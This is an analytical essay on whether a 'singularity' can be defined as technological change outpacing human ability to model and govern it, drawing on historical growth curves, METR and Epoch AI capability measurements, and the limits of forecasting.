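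The legal example is stronger than the general theory because it identifies a particular rule, the conditions it was written for and how those conditions changed. The theory depends on a chart of the world's total volume of information, but no institution has to process all of it. A food-safety agency's workload, for example, depends on how many products it oversees, how often they change and how well it can filter the information it receives, not on how many videos people upload.

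### How it differs from Kurzweil's definition

| Question | Kurzweil | Governance definition |
|---|---|---|
| Does it need superintelligence? | Yes. The 2045 date marks a quantity of nonbiological intelligence | No. Superintelligence is one possible cause |
| Does it depend on the observer? | Partly. Unenhanced people lose track, while enhanced people keep up | Yes. It depends on who is trying to model and govern |
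| Can it happen in one system alone? | No. It transforms the whole of human life | Yes |
| Can people reverse it? | No | Yes, if they slow the system or speed up their own revisions |
| Is it a point or a matter of degree? | A smooth process with a date attached | A matter of degree, with a threshold where R equals S |

A stock-market crash shows that the loss of human ability to model and govern change can be local and reversible. While falling prices trigger more selling, nobody can revise a model or a rule fast enough to control prices. Many exchanges now restore control by halting trading when prices fall too far, which gives traders time to reassess and lets the market reopen in an orderly way.

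The word "singularity" implies a break in history, so few people would apply it to a stock market disruption that lasts one afternoon. To keep that implication, the definition must require that people lose the ability to model and govern many connected systems at once, and that they cannot recover it by ordinary means such as halting trading. This brings the definition closer to Kurzweil's irreversible transformation, but a defender can accept that and still deny that the cause must be a superhuman mind. How many systems must be involved is a matter of judgement, and none of these writers gives a number.

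The threshold answers a criticism of Kurzweil's date. An exponential curve has no special point, as Toby Walsh and others have said, but two different curves can cross. Suppose revision time stays at five years while shelf life starts at twenty years and shrinks by 5% a year. The two are equal after about 27 years. The ratio of revision time to shelf life rises gradually, from 0.95 a year before the crossing to 1.05 a year after it. The definition can therefore, in principle, supply a date without implying a sudden event.

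### Whose ability, and compared with when

Whether change has outpaced "human ability" depends on whether the term refers to one person, a state, or people equipped with AI tools.

Whether one person understands a technology is too strict a test of humanity's ability to model it. In a 2014 essay for Singularity Weblog, the economist Ted Chu pointed out that almost nobody knows in detail how a smartphone or a car works, and he didn't consider this radically new. People manage by comparing what they cannot grasp to something familiar and by using only part of the available information. Chu's argument works for users. A driver needs no model of the brakes because engineers and inspectors have one. If they lost it too, metaphors would not be enough to keep the brakes working.

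States and their agencies are a better test, since they pool the knowledge of many specialists and can enforce limits. But their abilities differ. A large country may be able to regulate a company that a small country can only ask for information. Ideas, at least, are easy to share. Homer-Dixon relies on the economist Paul Romer's point that one person's use of an idea doesn't limit anyone else's. A small state can therefore copy a good rule without inventing it, though it still needs inspectors, courts and money to carry it out.

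If AI tools count as part of human ability, the same progress that shortens S may shorten R. Officials might keep pace by using a model to draft rules or find faults in a system. But counting tools this way could make the definition impossible to meet, because any machine that controlled a system well could count as a tool. Kurzweil's merger raises the same problem, since people keep up only if the machine part of the mind counts as part of them. A reasonable test is whether people still choose the limits and can find out when the tool exceeds them. By that test, a regulator who uses software to check a thousand reports is still governing, but one who approves whatever the software recommends, with no way to detect an error, is not.

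The definition also implies that people used to be able to govern these systems, so it needs a baseline. A better baseline than complete control, which no state has ever had, would be how well a system was governed at some stated date. This adapts Homer-Dixon's approach to defining the requirement for ingenuity. He asked how much ingenuity would keep satisfaction constant, and admitted that this benchmark was arbitrary and served as a tool for analysis. The equivalent requirement here is the amount of modelling and rule-making needed to keep the system as well governed as it was at the chosen date. For example, an air-safety authority could ask what it would need to do to match its safety record from 2000 with today's aircraft and traffic.

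The result depends on the choice of time horizon and on how much people want. In Homer-Dixon's example, a society that consumes a renewable resource faster than it regrows needs little ingenuity to stay satisfied for a few years, because it can use up the stock, but much more to stay satisfied for generations. Similarly, a government may look competent over one term of office but not over fifty years. In Penguin Random House's *Author Q&A*, Homer-Dixon said that values help determine how much ingenuity a society needs, because materially intensive lives require more. If voters come to expect fewer deaths on the roads, a government can fall short of the new standard without having become any worse at governing, so the baseline has to fix the standard as well as the date.

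### The objection that every age would have met it

People have made this complaint for well over a century. The American historian Henry Adams used numbers to support it in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography. He estimated that the power the world drew from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. As a check, he took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905 and halved it for every decade back to 1835, which gave 234 horsepower, a figure he considered close enough for his purposes. He thought the complexity of knowledge had grown at the same rate. "An average mind had succumbed already in 1850", he wrote, and by 1900 it could no longer understand the problem. Perhaps one or two hundred people in the world could follow the mathematics of the new physics.

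Adams also described a loss of control. He wrote that railways approached "the carnage of war", that cars and firearms ravaged society, and that forces flung people about as if they were holding a live wire. He concluded that the movement would require "a new social mind" if it continued for one more generation, but that generation passed without one. Coal power also did not keep doubling every decade, as it would then have risen a thousandfold by 2004. Adams himself noted that people in every age had complained that nature hurried them, and that the mind had so far always managed to react.

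Toffler repeated the warning in 1970. Colvin (2017), *The Shockingly Prescient 1970 Social Theory That Explains the World Right Now*, published in *Fortune*, says that too much change, too fast, had arguably become the predominant force in society. A February 2026 Jefferson Public Radio column, *The Singularity Is Not Near—It’s Already Here*, also cites Toffler and describes institutions "designed for a slower world" as buckling. It says this time is different because the Industrial Revolution took generations, which gave people time to adapt. The 1974 essay in McCarthy's files casts doubt on that contrast. It says that electric lighting, central heating, telephones, cars, films and radio all came into common use between 1890 and 1930, well within one lifetime, and argues that technology had changed daily life much more slowly in the thirty years before 1974.

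If such observers were right, the definition applies to every period and does not identify a particular point. If they were wrong, people are evidently bad at judging when change has outrun them, and there is little reason to trust the same judgement now. A third possibility is that the break occurred long ago. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) argued, half in jest, that the singularity was the Industrial Revolution and was over by the end of 1918. He found all the usual signs in the nineteenth century, including technological growth that even geniuses could not extrapolate and a disorienting transformation of human life.

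Shalizi argued that the vast inhuman systems of information-processing and control that people expect from a singularity already exist as markets and modern bureaucracies. Homer-Dixon and Allenby regard such institutions as part of society's means of coping, but Shalizi thinks they have escaped human control, so that even the people who staff them count for little. The economic historian DeLong takes up Shalizi's idea but divides the change since 1750 into two stages, the second running from 1870 to 2010. The definition is too vague to identify a singularity if it allows both Shalizi's end date of 1918 and DeLong's of 2010.

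The writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, first posted in 2006, that the singularity always appears close because the apparent bend in an exponential curve moves with the observer. Benjamin Franklin could therefore have concluded in 1800 that the singularity was arriving then. Kelly also argued that people can recognize a real change of this kind only after it has happened. The people who invented language, for example, did not realize at the time that they were doing so.

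Kurzweil (2006) replied within the year in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, accepting that the curve is smooth but arguing that the same growth can have very different consequences. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, only a few thousand scientists were interested. Ten years later the network doubled from 10 million nodes to 20 million, which looks identical on a logarithmic graph but affected far more people.

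The governance definition depends on how the curve of change compares with what people can do, not on the curve's shape, so Kelly's first argument does little to weaken it. His second is more serious, since people may not know that their models have failed. Even so, some of the signs are visible at the time. An official can record when a rule took effect and whether the system it described still existed. In a 2026 discussion of Kelly's essay, a reader objected that the singularity had always been about new forms of coordination that reorganise everything beneath them, not about the rate of change. A reply that appears to come from Kelly accepted this and added that such a shift could happen "any day now".

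### A constant gap and a widening one

The best answer to the objection is that a steady lag is different from a growing one. A regulator who is always five years late may do a tolerable job for a century. Accidents occur, the public demands action, new rules follow, and the lag stays about the same. Homer-Dixon describes a similar correction in economics, where scarcity raises prices and gives people a reason to look for solutions. If such corrections have normally kept the lag steady since 1850, the strain Adams described could be real without leading to the outcome he predicted.

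The two cases differ in the ratio R/S. Suppose a rule remains usable until the technology it covers has become four times as powerful, so that S is two doubling times. With Adams's ten-year doubling, S is twenty years, and a five-year revision time gives a ratio of 0.25. Steady exponential growth leaves the ratio unchanged, so it was the same in 1900 as in 1850, although the power in use had risen 32-fold. With a doubling every year, S falls to two years and the ratio rises to 2.5.

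| Doubling time | Shelf life (S) | Revision time (R) | R/S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20 years | 5 years | 0.25 |
| 5 years | 10 years | 5 years | 0.5 |
| 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 2.5 |
| 10 years | 20 years | 25 years | 1.25 |

In this simple model, the gap widens only if doubling times get shorter or revision takes longer, so fast growth is not enough. Kurzweil's figures for computing power per dollar since 2005 imply a longer doubling time than he had expected, so that trend alone is not evidence that the gap is widening. Revision may take longer for reasons unrelated to any one technology. If connected systems all need new rules at once, officials must deal with them in turn, and R rises even though the officials work as quickly as before.

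The level matters as well as the direction. A ratio that climbs from 0.1 to 0.2 has doubled and still leaves people in control. A ratio that has stood at 2 for a century would mean that people never governed the system in the first place. To show that a singularity in this sense is under way, someone would have to find a ratio that was once below 1 and has risen above it, or is heading there. Several kinds of evidence would count:

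- forecasts of a given accuracy reach less far ahead than they used to for the same kind of system;
- the time from the first well-documented harm to an effective rule has not fallen to match, when researchers compare railways, cars, aircraft and software by the same method;
- investigators can explain a smaller share of serious failures after the event;
- gaps that used to close after an accident now stay open.

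Complaints about the pace of life would not count, since people have long made them. A gap between what citizens want and what governments provide would count only if it were measured against a fixed standard. Allenby quotes a US National Intelligence Council forecast that this gap will probably persist and grow, but it could grow simply because people expect more. Homer-Dixon predicted in 1995 that some poor societies would face a widening ingenuity gap, and hoped that researchers would eventually turn his terms into measurable quantities and predict where such gaps would appear. R and S need the same work, starting with a measure of how fast the systems are changing.

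## Measuring the pace of change

If the doubling time is constant, however short, the time needed to revise models and rules stays the same relative to how long they remain useful. Evidence that change is outpacing our ability to model and govern it must therefore show that doubling times are shrinking. If they shrink fast enough, the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Researchers have fitted curves of this kind to world population, economic output and the number of papers about AI. Direct measures of AI cover only a few years, and their results conflict on whether progress has sped up again since 2025.

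### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

In exponential growth, a quantity increases at a rate proportional to its size, or dx/dt = kx. Suppose instead that the rate is proportional to the square of its size, so that dx/dt = kx². The solution takes three steps, starting from a value x0 at time 0:

1. Divide both sides by x², which gives dx/x² = k dt.
2. Integrate from time 0 to time t, which gives 1/x0 − 1/x = kt.
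3. Rearrange to get x = x0/(1 − k × x0 × t).

The denominator of that fraction reaches zero when t = 1/(k × x0). The quantity is finite until then and undefined at that moment. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and the curve is a hyperbola. If x0 is 1 and k is 0.1, the quantity starts out growing at 10% a year, as an exponential could, but its growth rate then rises while an exponential's stays constant.

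| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no value |

A quantity that grows hyperbolically might take 5 years to double, then 2.5 years, then 1.25, so that infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. In the first two years, though, it differs by less than 3% from an exponential curve with the same starting value and initial growth rate. That difference is smaller than the error in most economic or historical data.

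Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, showed that a quantity whose rate of increase is proportional to its nth power reaches infinity in finite time for any n greater than 1, not just 2. The time remaining is 1 / [(n − 1) × the current growth rate]. A quantity growing at 10% a year would therefore reach infinity in ten years if n is 2, and in a hundred years if n is 1.1. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the quantity, growth is double exponential, as in Kurzweil's equations, and the quantity never reaches infinity.

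Kendiukhov applied this to machines that design their successors. In his model, AI improves exponentially as long as people are the engineers, and switches to the squared equation once it matches them. He assumed that people were 100 times as capable as computers and that computers doubled in power every 18 months. Under these assumptions, AI catches up in about ten years and reaches infinity a little over two years later. He offered the numbers as an illustration, and wrote that the exponential trends of the time were fully consistent with the model. Those trends are equally consistent with the switch never happening, because n after the switch can't be determined from measurements made before it.

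### The population equation and 13 November 2026

The best-known finite-time singularity concerns people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They fitted a curve to estimates of world population covering nearly 2,000 years:

population = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

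For 1900, the term in brackets is 126.87. Raised to the power 0.99, it is about 121, and the formula gives 1.48 billion people. This is within about 10% of modern estimates, which are around 1.6 billion.

Von Foerster and his colleagues also proposed an explanation for the shape of the curve. In most species, more individuals mean more competition, and growth slows. People cooperate and pass on what they learn, so a larger population may get better at feeding itself and grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer later built a growth model on the similar idea that more people produce more inventions, which in turn support more people.

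The formula requires the growth rate to keep rising, from 1% a year in 1928 to 2% in 1977 and 4% in 2002. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then declined. Kendiukhov puts the break at about 1970. Total population was already above the formula's curve by then, so it didn't fall below the curve until the mid-1990s. Someone who tracked only the total would have missed the mechanism's failure for more than twenty years.

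The theory that better technology leads to more births failed because families began having fewer children even as technology kept improving. The world average fell from about five children per woman in the 1960s to a little over two, as more children survived, more girls went to school and contraception spread.

The formula gives roughly 179 billion people for 13 November 2025 and about 62 trillion for the day before the singularity. On the predicted day of the singularity, the world had about 8.3 billion people, and the population was growing by less than 1% a year. The 1960 paper put a margin of 5.5 years on its date, but even with the latest date within that margin and the other constants unchanged, the formula would give about 33 billion people now.

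The date at which a fitted curve reaches infinity is therefore best read as the latest date by which the model must fail. The population equation had to stop applying by November 2026, and it stopped more than fifty years earlier because of a factor it did not include. Physicists who study such curves, including Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, treat the infinity as a sign of a coming change of regime. Population growth slowed in the new regime, but nothing in the formula indicated which direction the change would take.

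### Tests on the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for a singularity in ordinary economic statistics, using the word to mean a sharp, lasting acceleration of growth driven by computing. As Kendiukhov points out, Nordhaus did not distinguish growth that reaches infinity from growth that never does.

Nordhaus considered two routes by which advances in computing could speed up economic growth. On the demand side, goods that depend on computing become cheaper, people spend a growing share of their money on them, and the fastest-improving sector comes to make up most of the economy. This requires people to buy enough more to outweigh the lower price. If a price halves and they buy only 50% more, they spend a quarter less on that good, and its sector shrinks as a share of the economy. On the supply side, computers and software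 replace workers. If the replacement is easy enough, capital takes an ever larger share of income, and output can eventually grow as fast as machines improve.

Each route leaves signs in the data, but most were missing. Spending had not shifted towards the goods whose productivity was rising fastest, and productivity growth had not accelerated. The two signs that did appear were rises in capital's share of income and in the share of computers and software within capital, but both were so slow that Nordhaus's extrapolation put the acceleration roughly a century away. His revised version, published in a journal in 2021, also concluded that the singularity is not near.

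Later economists can run his tests on new data, and his own data came before the recent language models. But statistics for the whole economy respond late. A sector that makes up 5% of the economy and grows by 20% a year adds only one percentage point to national growth. Failed tests therefore show that the acceleration had not reached the economy as a whole, but it could already have begun in individual sectors.

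In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, fitted an equation with random shocks to estimates of the world's economic output since 10,000 BCE. The best fit had an exponent of about 1.55, so each doubling of output raised the growth rate by about 46%. In the median simulation, output became infinite in 2047.

Roodman did not take that as a literal forecast. He noted that growth since about 1970 had been slower than the model predicted, which makes a large difference to the date. With Roodman's exponent and actual growth of about 3% a year, Kendiukhov's formula reaches infinity in about sixty years, or around 2080 counting from 2019. The early data are also weak, since historians estimate ancient output largely from population. Much of the support for Roodman's model therefore comes from the same period in which von Foerster's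 equation worked. When Roodman added natural resources that production uses up, the model could produce collapse as well as explosive growth, and he took instability to be the main lesson.

### One curve out of five

Pedersen, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post from early 2026, applied hyperbolas to AI. He chose five series:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge;
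- the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that a dollar buys from a model;
- the time between major model releases, inverted so that shorter counts as better;
- the number of research papers on "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear in AI models without anyone designing them;
- the share of code written by the assistant Copilot.

For each series, Pedersen tried many dates at which the hyperbola could reach infinity and recorded how well each curve fitted the data. A very distant date makes the hyperbola nearly straight, so if the fit keeps improving as the date moves later, a line describes the data better and the series doesn't yield a date. Only the count of papers had a best fit at a finite date, which was in 2034. Pedersen concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while people were "freaking out" at an accelerating one.

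He acknowledged several weaknesses. The result depends entirely on one series, and the Copilot series has only two points, which a hyperbola with two free constants always fits perfectly. After a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, he corrected them, but the date did not change because MMLU had no influence on it.

More fundamentally, the test compares a hyperbola only with a straight line. An exponential also curves upwards, so it can pass the test too. For example, counts of 1, 2 and 4 in years 0, 1 and 2 double each year, but the hyperbola 12/(4 − t) − 2 also fits them exactly. It reaches infinity in year 4, when steady doubling would give 16. Pedersen would have needed to show that a hyperbola fits better than an exponential, and also better than an S-curve, since interest in a research topic usually levels off.

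Pedersen's conclusion about machines also goes too far. MMLU scores and shares of code cannot exceed 100%, so they could never reach infinity. He took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, so a straight line for that metric means exponential improvement. The post shows that a count of papers can rise faster than a capability score, but it does not measure how many surprises people can absorb, which is what he takes the 2034 date to represent.

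### Task horizons and the capabilities index

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the most widely used measure of pace. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success to the time people needed. The model's 50% task horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon may take more or less than two hours to do a two-hour task, and it can still fail at shorter ones.

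The values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and its later updates. A March 2026 correction lowered the January table's figures for recent models by up to 20%.

| Model | Date | 50% task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | about 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
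| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In the January table, the horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic later measured a doubling time of about four months. Nine other benchmarks, in fields from mathematics to self-driving, improved at rates generally similar to the older seven-month figure, according to METR's *Featured Research* page. If a rule stays usable until AI can handle tasks four times as long, a fall in the doubling time from 196 days to four months shortens the rule's usable life from about thirteen months to eight.

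METR's tasks have since become too easy to measure the strongest models reliably. By November 2025, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), most of the tasks took people eight hours or less, models had already solved many of them, and METR was building longer ones. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* in May 2026 that the longest takes 30 hours. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. When a model passes nearly every task, the result depends on a handful of the hardest ones, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable. Longer tasks are slow to make because someone has to spend weeks on a task to establish that it takes weeks. The horizon series therefore cannot show whether the pace changed after the spring of 2026.

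The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, avoids part of this problem by combining many benchmarks. It uses a method from school testing to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. In its basic form, the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty))), where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success on that benchmark by the same factor. A straight line on the index over time is therefore closer to steady exponential growth than to improvement by fixed amounts, and a steeper line means the odds double faster.

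The best model's score on Epoch's index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. From GPT-5 to Astra it rose about 16 points a year, so the index shows one acceleration in 2024 and an almost steady pace afterwards.

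The 2024 acceleration coincided with reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability and found that progress had sped up on three. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend about two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch cautioned that several other curves fitted each measure well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

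### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the company's earlier trend in spring 2026. Todd thought it was too early to call this an acceleration, since the score came from a single model and might reflect an unusually large increase in the computing power used to train it. METR staff then examined the question while working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

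METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which, according to hugobowne in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, covers around 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

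Unreleased models make a large difference to this result. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who sees only the public models can still argue that Mythos was a single jump on an otherwise unchanged trend. The newer internal models make that argument much harder to defend. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic had not yet released.

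The estimate also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR had two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Only the first explanation would make the acceleration partly an artefact.

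METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration, which answers Todd's doubt. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If the pace had doubled, this would mean that without AI it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. People still direct the work, and the gain comes mainly from AI assistance, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

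This is the feedback loop that Good described and Kendiukhov put into an equation, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is running away. METR's headline figure compares one slope before October 2025 with one slope after it. A single increase in slope is as consistent with a one-time step to a faster pace as with continuing acceleration, and a year of data is a short period for distinguishing them. METR mentioned signs that some growth rates had risen further, and it found no serious bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months. It also said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment and that it was not confident in the current one.

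Few outsiders can check any of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The public has a number for the pace at one company but must trust METR's judgement for much of the reasoning behind it.

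Even the company may learn of a change late. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Productivity, software and adoption

Estimates of AI's effect shrink as the group measured gets larger. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic reported eight times as much code per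 engineer in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and acknowledged that this overstates the productivity gain. Outside the company, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

People can even report that AI sped them up when it slowed them down. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial has become difficult to repeat because developers now avoid submitting tasks they might have to do without AI (METR, 2026). If they hold back the tasks where AI helps most, a repeat trial will underestimate the benefit.

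MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. The gap between coding and releases could arise if writing code takes a little over a third of the work behind a release. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast while testing, design and review stay the same, the whole release becomes only about 1.3 times as fast.

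AI adoption is also growing more slowly than capability. On the same US Census question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Minneapolis Federal Reserve's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate the share would double in a little over two years, while the task horizon doubles in about four months. Large companies are moving faster: McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of those with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

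The economy as a whole changes more slowly still. US output per hour has grown by about 2% a year on average since the late 1940s, which doubles it every 35 years. Most rules cover what banks, hospitals and factories do, so how long those rules stay adequate depends more on these slower measures than on what the best model in a laboratory can do. Computer security is an important exception, because a model that can break into a company's network affects that company whether or not it has adopted AI.

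## How forecasting breaks down

Regulations take years to write and put into effect, so the people who write them need to know both how fast a system is changing now and what it will be like when the regulations take effect. Their forecasts can fail in three ways. Small errors can grow until the forecast is useless, the rules that the system follows can change, and people can react to the forecast in ways that make it false. AI forecasters face all three problems.

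### Small errors grow

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across the first problem in 1961, when he restarted a computer simulation of the weather using numbers rounded to three decimal places instead of six. The new run followed the old one for a while and then bore no resemblance to it. In such a system, the prediction horizon (how far ahead a forecast stays accurate enough to be of use) is roughly:

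T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

- T is the prediction horizon.
- δ is the error in the starting measurement.
- Δ is the largest error the user can tolerate.
- λ is the rate at which errors grow, so that an error of δ becomes δ × e^(λt) after time t.

The formula comes from setting δ × e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T. Halving δ adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the logarithm, so T rises by about 0.69/λ, which is the time an error takes to double. This gain is the same however accurate the measurements already were. Suppose temperature errors double every two days, thermometers are accurate to 0.1 degrees, and the user can tolerate an error of 3.2 degrees. The error reaches that limit after five doublings, or ten days. Thermometers twice as accurate would extend the forecast to twelve days, and a twenty-day forecast would need thermometers 32 times as accurate.

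Nobody has shown that AI progress is chaotic in this way, but an error in its growth rate has a similar effect. METR's estimates of the task horizon's doubling time range from 89 days to about seven months, depending on the period. The table compares doubling times of 89 days and 207 days (about seven months).

| Time ahead | Growth if doubling takes 89 days | Growth if doubling takes 207 days | Ratio between the forecasts |
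|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 17-fold | 3.4-fold | 5 |
| 2 years | 290-fold | 12-fold | 26 |
| 3 years | about 5,000-fold | about 39-fold | 129 |

After three years, a model that starts with a one-hour horizon would reach a horizon of about one working week on the slower trend and about two and a half years of full-time work on the faster one. The ratio between the two forecasts doubles every 156 days, so a planner who is unsure which trend is right and can tolerate a fourfold error can forecast only about ten months ahead.

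An error in the starting level distorts a forecast much less than an error in the growth rate. If the true starting task horizon is half of what METR measured, and the doubling time is 89 days, every later milestone arrives 89 days late. An error in the growth rate shifts distant milestones more than near ones, and an error in how fast that rate is rising shifts them even more. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people strongly disagree about whether task horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and that this disagreement can lead to "vastly different predictions".

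### The rules change

Forecasters who extend a trend line assume that whatever produced the past pattern will keep operating. The population equation of 1960, for example, had no term for families choosing to have fewer children. Adding the missing term afterwards is easy, but the earlier data may contain almost no evidence of it.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea of the singularity. One contributor remarked that a simple resistive term can make any singularity non-singular, and that there is always such a term. For example, if x starts at 1 and grows according to dx/dt = 0.1x², it reaches infinity in year 10. Subtracting 0.0001x³ from the growth rate slows growth and keeps x below 1,000. But in year 9, when x is about 10, the subtracted term reduces growth by only 1%. A forecaster with ordinary, noisy data would see no sign of the limit and would still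 predict that x will reach infinity within about a year.

Another contributor, Alexander Chislenko, thought forecasters tend to choose a trend just before it ends, because whatever is growing fastest attracts the most attention and is often about to peak. In his account, people extrapolated world population until it slowed, then energy use, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as big as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. However, computing power has kept growing since 1998, so a trend's popularity is at best a weak sign that it will stop.

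The rules can also change in ways that speed up growth. In the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, traced most of their disagreement to one such change, the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and find ways to get more out of a fixed stock of computers and data. Better systems then find further improvements, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it ends. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%.

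As with Kendiukhov's model, trends from before the change can't settle the matter, and the period in which machines take over may be short.

### The forecast changes the outcome

A forecast about people, unlike a weather forecast, can change the outcome it predicts. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a forecaster who knows how the public will react can sometimes still predict correctly by allowing for the reaction. Suppose 100,000 people would catch an illness if nobody warned them, and for every 1,000 cases officially forecast, people take enough care to prevent 500. A forecast of 100,000 cases would then lead to only 50,000. A forecast of about 67,000 would be correct, because people would prevent about 33,000.

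If people react suddenly to a forecast, there may be no correct forecast to publish. Suppose a government will pause AI development if experts put the chance of disaster above 20%. The chance is 30% without a pause and 5% with one. No number the experts publish would be correct. If they publish a number above 20%, the government pauses and the true chance is 5%. If they publish 20% or lower, the government does nothing and the true chance is 30%.

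Forecasters could publish two forecasts, one assuming that development is deliberately slowed and one assuming that it isn't. Many AI forecasters give only the second. That forecast is useful to a government deciding whether to act, but it is hard to check. If companies slow down and superintelligence does not arrive, the outcome doesn't show whether the forecast was right. A forecast of imminent superintelligence could also bring the date forward by persuading investors and rival companies to spend more.

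### Predicting a mind greater than one's own

Vinge's claim that people cannot see past the arrival of superhuman intelligence goes further than any of these problems, because it would apply even to a forecaster with perfect data. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to it in Hanson's 1998 collection. He separated three ideas that often go together: that progress will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will arrive, and that nobody can predict what follows. The first two could be true even if the third is false. The third is also a very strong claim, because it rules out any knowledge of what follows. If it were true, Bostrom argued, people would have no reason to try to steer the transition, because they could not anticipate the effects of anything they did.

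Bostrom thought some predictions were possible. If several superintelligences competed, economic reasoning would help predict their behaviour. More importantly, people would build the first one and could influence its values, and it would then have the power to make the world fit those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values its likely creators hold and work out which future each would lead to. Bostrom accepted that working this out might be difficult, since someone who knew that a superintelligence would maximise pleasure might still not know what arrangement of matter would do so.

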